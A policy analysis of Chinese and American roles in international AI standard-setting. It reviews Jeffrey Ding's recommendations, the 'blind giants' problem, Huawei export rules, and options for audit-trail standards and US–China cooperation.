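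Sheehan and Feldgoise are less worried about the ITU because many companies ignore its standards. That is reassuring for products sold in the United States, but less so for surveillance systems bought by governments without their own standards. It matters how many governments adopted the facial recognition standards and whether they bought different equipment as a result, but neither is known.

China can also benefit from an ITU standard that no other country uses, because World Trade Organization rules favor international standards. As Sheehan and Feldgoise explain, China can get a domestic standard approved by the ITU and then require it at home as an "international" one. This puts foreign companies at a disadvantage in the Chinese market.

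Infrastructure deals could spread Chinese standards without going through an international committee. *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards*, a DigiChina expert forum, includes the argument that package deals along the Belt and Road could create technological lock-in and then political dependency. A country that buys a railway built to Chinese specifications, for instance, may later have to rely on Chinese suppliers for signals and spare parts. China's standards agency points to eight major railway projects that use Chinese standards, including Indonesia's Jakarta-Bandung high-speed line.

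It isn't clear how much lock-in Chinese standards have created beyond railways. China has signed 65 standardization agreements with 48 countries, according to SESEC, but Chinese standards experts have said many such agreements have "no substance." Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of lock-in apart from some overseas railways. Counting signed agreements is therefore no better than counting proposals as a measure of influence. Contracts and maintenance costs would be more informative.

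In the War on the Rocks article *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Audrye Wong warns about cheap open-weight models and argues that setting standards helps a country keep its technological lead and gives its companies an edge abroad. She sees a risk even while American companies have the most capable systems. She also thinks China is winning diplomatic support in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods, while Washington remains wary of multilateral forums. Chinese writers also connect software with standards. *China's AI Gambit* (Liu, 2025) treats open-source technology and standards-building as parts of one strategy for expanding abroad.

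Wong has identified a form of influence that can't be measured by counting SC 42 posts. But many people can use a Chinese model without adopting Chinese standards. DeepSeek, for example, uses an American programming interface. Her argument would be much stronger with evidence that foreign developers were adopting Chinese data formats, safety rules or tests along with the models. Tests are a good place to look for such evidence, because China's national AI committee planned in 2025 to promote its benchmarks internationally, according to SESEC. If foreign laboratories start reporting their results on those benchmarks, China will have gained influence over how the world measures AI, even if SC 42 never votes on them.

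## What did Ding recommend, and how does it bear on global AI governance?

In his April 2021 essay for the roundtable by de La Bruyère and colleagues, Ding recommended that the United States do more in international standards bodies without copying China's top-down system. The government would support its own experts throughout the writing of a standard, help pay for major international meetings, and press standards bodies to strengthen anonymous voting and tighten the rules on who may take part. American companies would remain free to form alliances with foreign firms, including Chinese ones.

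These are modest reforms, and Ding credited several of them to a February 2020 report by the US-China Business Council. Some analysts in the United States, Germany and Japan wanted a "tech alliance" of democracies to check China's influence over standards. But Ding expected companies from all three countries to keep deepening their standards partnerships with Chinese firms.

Funding matters because standards take years to write. An expert who misses the first two years of a three-year project arrives after the drafters have settled most of the text. Large companies can afford to send someone to every meeting, but a university or a small agency often can't. Hosting a meeting also makes it cheaper for many local experts to attend, as a large Chinese delegation did when SC 42 first met in Beijing. Grants for meetings in the United States would achieve less if foreign experts couldn't get visas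 in time.

Anonymous voting protects participants from pressure at home. An official could still tell a Chinese company to support Huawei's proposal, but couldn't check whether it had obeyed. Lenovo's founder might have avoided the public backlash of 2018 with anonymous voting. But companies and citizens also lose a way to check how their own representatives voted. The reform would change little in SC 42, because experts settle most points in open discussion and each country has a single vote.

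### The "blind giants" argument

Ding's case against copying China rests on Paul David's "blind giants" problem, in which governments have the most influence over a standard when they know the least about the alternatives. Suppose only ten companies have chosen between two incompatible formats for messages between AI agents. A government that orders twenty systems in the first format may well determine which one becomes standard, because later companies will want to connect with as many others as possible. But nobody has yet run either format on a large scale, so officials can't know which one will fail under heavy traffic. Once 10,000 companies use the second format, the same order makes hardly any difference.

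Ding concluded that too much government intervention could lock in standards worse than those the market would have produced. David was more open to intervention and thought governments could use their early influence to keep rival technologies viable until people had learned more about them. This would favor spending on tests and experiments over choosing a winner. In March, NIST (2026) presented plans for an "AI Accelerator" to create "gold standards" that would help American companies and users trust AI and predict how it will operate. Better measurement would help governments make informed decisions, but endorsing particular designs early would bring back the problem David described, in which governments choose before they know enough.

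Markets can lock in poor designs too. In his 2019 report for GovAI, Cihon lists the QWERTY keyboard and VHS among standards that emerged from market forces. He warns that companies may promote a proprietary standard for private gain even when the result is worse for everyone. Economists still dispute whether QWERTY is an inferior layout.

Safety is a harder problem for a market-led approach. Cihon distinguishes standards that companies want to follow from those that somebody has to enforce. A phone maker gains nothing by departing from the Wi-Fi standard, since its phones would no longer connect. But a polluter saves money by ignoring a pollution standard while other people bear the harm. AI developers can face the same temptation. Suppose a safety test takes three months. If two rival laboratories both run it, neither falls behind. If only one runs it, the other releases its model first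 and may take the customers. Each laboratory is better off skipping the test whatever its rival does, even if both would rather both ran it than neither. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is a good reason to doubt that companies will produce enough safety standards by themselves.

Another objection to the restraint Ding recommends is that it could let a coordinated rival shape the standards. An August 2020 article in War on the Rocks warned that Chinese domination of standardization could hold back better solutions whenever Beijing had another agenda. It called for an American national strategy that would protect the consensus-based system and involve China where possible. As an example of the harm from not participating, Cihon cites the US machine tool industry, which did not try to influence international standards and declined steeply under foreign competition. The German and Italian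 industries took part and remained strong, though standards were almost certainly not the only cause.

Both objections support spending more public money on standards, as Ding wanted, but neither shows that officials would choose better designs than engineers. The safety problem also calls for a way to make companies follow a standard that costs them money, and Ding's list of reforms doesn't include one.

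### How excluding Huawei backfired

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the technology that companies may supply to a listed firm without a license. Under American export rules, explaining unpublished technology to someone can count as supplying it. An American engineer who described a new way of handling weak signals at a 5G meeting might therefore have broken the law if Huawei's engineers were in the room. Because of this risk, some companies stopped working with Huawei on 5G protocols. Huawei's engineers could keep contributing, so the uncertainty weakened the American position in meetings where Washington feared Chinese influence.

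The June 2020 rule permitting these exchanges covered only Huawei and its affiliates. The department had also listed several Chinese AI companies in October 2019, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, but it didn't extend the permission to the rest of the list until September 2022. For almost three years, American firms that wanted to discuss AI standards with those companies faced much the same legal uncertainty.

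ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) attributes American strength in technology partly to the open standards system, in which experts from around the world cooperate and compete. Sheehan and Feldgoise see China's efforts to deepen its participation, and an American overreaction to those efforts, as dangers to that system.

There are still good reasons to keep some military or security technology out of these discussions. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* proposes giving experts clearer instructions on what they may discuss when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Clear instructions in 2019 would have prevented much of the confusion over Huawei. They would also have put few secrets at risk, since standards meetings are meant to produce a document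 that other companies can read and use.

### What US policy adopted

US policy later moved toward several of Ding's recommendations, although he was one of many people making them. The Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy matched his aims of wider participation and industry leadership. In 2024 NIST awarded $15 million to ASTM International, a standards organization, for a center whose work includes training. *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly favors a clear and consistent strategy for private-sector-led, market-driven standards.

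Senators Mark Warner and Marsha Blackburn came closest to Ding's proposal on meetings with their Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act, introduced in February 2024. It would have created a $10 million pilot program of grants for hosting standards meetings in the United States and required NIST to report to Congress on American participation in standards for AI and other emerging technologies. The bill had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Anonymous voting is harder for the US government to bring about, because ISO, IEC and the ITU write their own voting rules.

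ITIF agreed that China used standards for protectionist purposes but criticized the 2023 strategy. It thought the administration focused too much on national security, ignored similar protectionism by the European Union, and had not seriously consulted the companies that employ most of the experts, even though the strategy promised to keep industry in the lead. Luo and Tomatz of the US-China Business Council warned in *US and Chinese Standards Strategies Offer Support for Industry* that tying standards more closely to political goals could make the two countries' standards less compatible. Government money could then increase American participation in standard-setting while reducing compatibility, one of the main benefits of participating.

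The second Trump administration's goal of American dominance in international AI standards is even further from Ding's view that such standards should work for everyone. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the 2025 AI Action Plan as a shift from denying China technology to competing for control of the global AI ecosystem. It cites the plan's aim of exporting hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies as one package. A country that buys the whole package might have less reason to help write shared standards.

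### How standards could make AI safer

As his main alternative to the zero-sum view, Ding proposed that shared standards could make digital technology safer for everyone. His example was a requirement for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI, an idea he took from an April 2020 report by Miles Brundage and many other researchers. An audit trail records what a system did and what information it used. If a hospital's AI system gives a patient with a heart attack a low priority, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it recommended and whether a nurse overruled it. Without those records, they may be unable to tell whether the error came from the model or from an incorrect blood pressure reading.

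If hospitals kept records in a common format, investigators could compare failures across hospitals and suppliers. Airlines learn from one another's accidents in a similar way because aircraft carry flight recorders that meet common requirements. Chinese and American hospitals would both benefit, and neither country would lose from the other's improvement. The idea has gained support since 2021. SC 42 has taken up a standard on logging by AI systems, and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically.

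Audit trails that help investigators find faults could also help a government find out who asked a chatbot about a protest. A standard would need to specify who may read the records and how long companies keep them, and the United States and China are much less likely to agree on those rules than on a file format.

Ding relied on Cihon for evidence that international standards can change behavior. By 2017, organizations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had spread to 171 countries, with more than 360,000 certificates, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Companies paid this partly because certification improved their standing with regulators. But Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects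 AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

Cihon hoped that AI standards could build trust between laboratories that don't want to reveal their research. A laboratory could publicly commit to a safety procedure and let outside auditors check it, so rivals would learn something about its conduct without seeing its models. He suggested starting with a checklist where researchers record, before beginning a project, what the system should do and what precautions they have taken. Later versions might add certification and even real-time monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware. He also proposed a common way to measure what AI systems can do, comparable to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions. Governments could then use it to identify dangerous systems they wanted to limit.

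### Why standards have limits

Cihon says voluntary standards spread in several ways. Governments can write them into regulations or purchasing contracts, and multinational companies can demand them from suppliers. A company that has to meet a strict rule in one large market may lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that its competitors bear the cost too. DuPont, for example, supported a global ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the United States regulated them.

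All these routes depend on someone with power choosing to use it. World Trade Organization rules put some pressure on governments, but they cover products and the processes for making them, so they wouldn't apply to a laboratory's basic research. They also let countries depart from international standards for urgent safety or national security reasons. Cihon reports that by 2015 members had given notice of some 25,000 national measures and raised 473 concerns, but there had been only six disputes.

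Another weakness was that few leading AI organizations took part. In 2019 Google and Microsoft were the only ones on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British equivalent. A safety standard written without the most advanced laboratories may miss the risks they know best, and those laboratories have less reason to follow it.

Cihon noted that consensus can take time but said little else about speed, and the slowness of standard-setting has become a serious problem. If SC 42 had begun a standard for chatbots in July 2020, when NBR published Ding's commentary, and taken the usual three years, it would have finished in mid-2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Standards for keeping records or managing risk suffer less from delays, because they don't depend on the details of a particular model.

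### Where China and the United States might cooperate

Besides each organization's membership, von Ingersleben-Seip gives two reasons why American and Chinese experts cooperate on AI standards more readily than governments do: the issues under discussion and the "games" that participants play, meaning how each side's gains depend on what the other does. Two companies that prefer different data formats may still prefer a shared format to none, so they have a reason to compromise. Governments that disagree about whether police should scan faces in public have no comparable reason, because each can follow its own rule at home. She calls her evidence preliminary, but it suggests that test methods and file formats are worth taking to technical bodies even while diplomats are deadlocked.

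The method has limits because technical choices can also be ethical ones, such as how a committee defines fairness. Experts may reach agreement faster than governments partly because they leave ethical questions out.

Ding returned to the subject of US–Chinese cooperation in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), which he wrote with seven co-authors. They compared more than 40 government and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found shared concerns about algorithmic transparency and system reliability, among other subjects, and recommended these as topics for dialogue. Similar wording is only a starting point, though, because an American company may use "transparency" to mean explaining a decision to a customer, while a Chinese regulator may mean giving officials access to the algorithm.

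Some kinds of cooperation could also help a rival build more dangerous systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs this risk and that of revealing sensitive information, and identifies shared protocols and methods of verifying what AI developers are doing as suitable for cooperation. Both are close to ordinary standards work. Governments have also reached at least one narrow agreement on principle. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

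Government AI safety institutes could connect the technical work with diplomacy, because they employ specialists and can speak for a state. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three arrangements. One would begin with the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, another would build on consensus between the United States and China, and the third would include all countries. The US-China arrangement has become harder since the American institute's name and mission changed in 2025, because an agency instructed to secure national dominance is poorly placed to broker a compromise. Its engineers could still compare tests with Chinese colleagues.

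### China's proposals for global governance

China has been pressing for a larger role for governments since before Ding's 2021 essay. He connected its standards work with "cyber sovereignty," the belief that each state should control its own internet, and with its preference for the United Nations over bodies run by companies and civil society. In September 2020, for example, China announced a Global Data Security Initiative aimed at keeping data in the country where companies collect it.

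At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. China also published an action plan that supported faster work on AI standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. According to an article in Geopolitical Monitor, Beijing wants to base the new organization in Shanghai and have it complement the UN's work. The article also warns that China seeks to use multilateral institutions to advance its own preferences, partly through early influence over standards.

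Xi Jinping addressed the 2026 conference himself. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes that Xi presented China as a collaborator amid a growing contest with the United States for influence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) includes an analysis of Xi's "open AI" strategy by Kristy Loke, who worked with Ding on the 2025 study of dialogue topics. Open models and seats in a new organization could appeal to countries that can't afford to build advanced AI or send experts to dozens of committees.

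These countries could benefit even if China's motives are self-interested. Much depends on whether the Shanghai organization mainly offers training and leaves drafting to ISO and IEC, or starts writing rules its members must adopt. Joining would let other governments try to influence that choice, but it would also lend the organization legitimacy before anyone knew how it would work.

Wong thinks Washington's preference for light regulation may be weakening now that Anthropic has announced that its Mythos model could exploit previously unknown security flaws on an unprecedented scale. Hospitals, banks and power companies in both China and the United States use software with such flaws. A shared procedure for testing models and reporting the flaws they find would be a practical subject for cooperation, provided the reports reached the people repairing the software before they reached either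 country's hackers.
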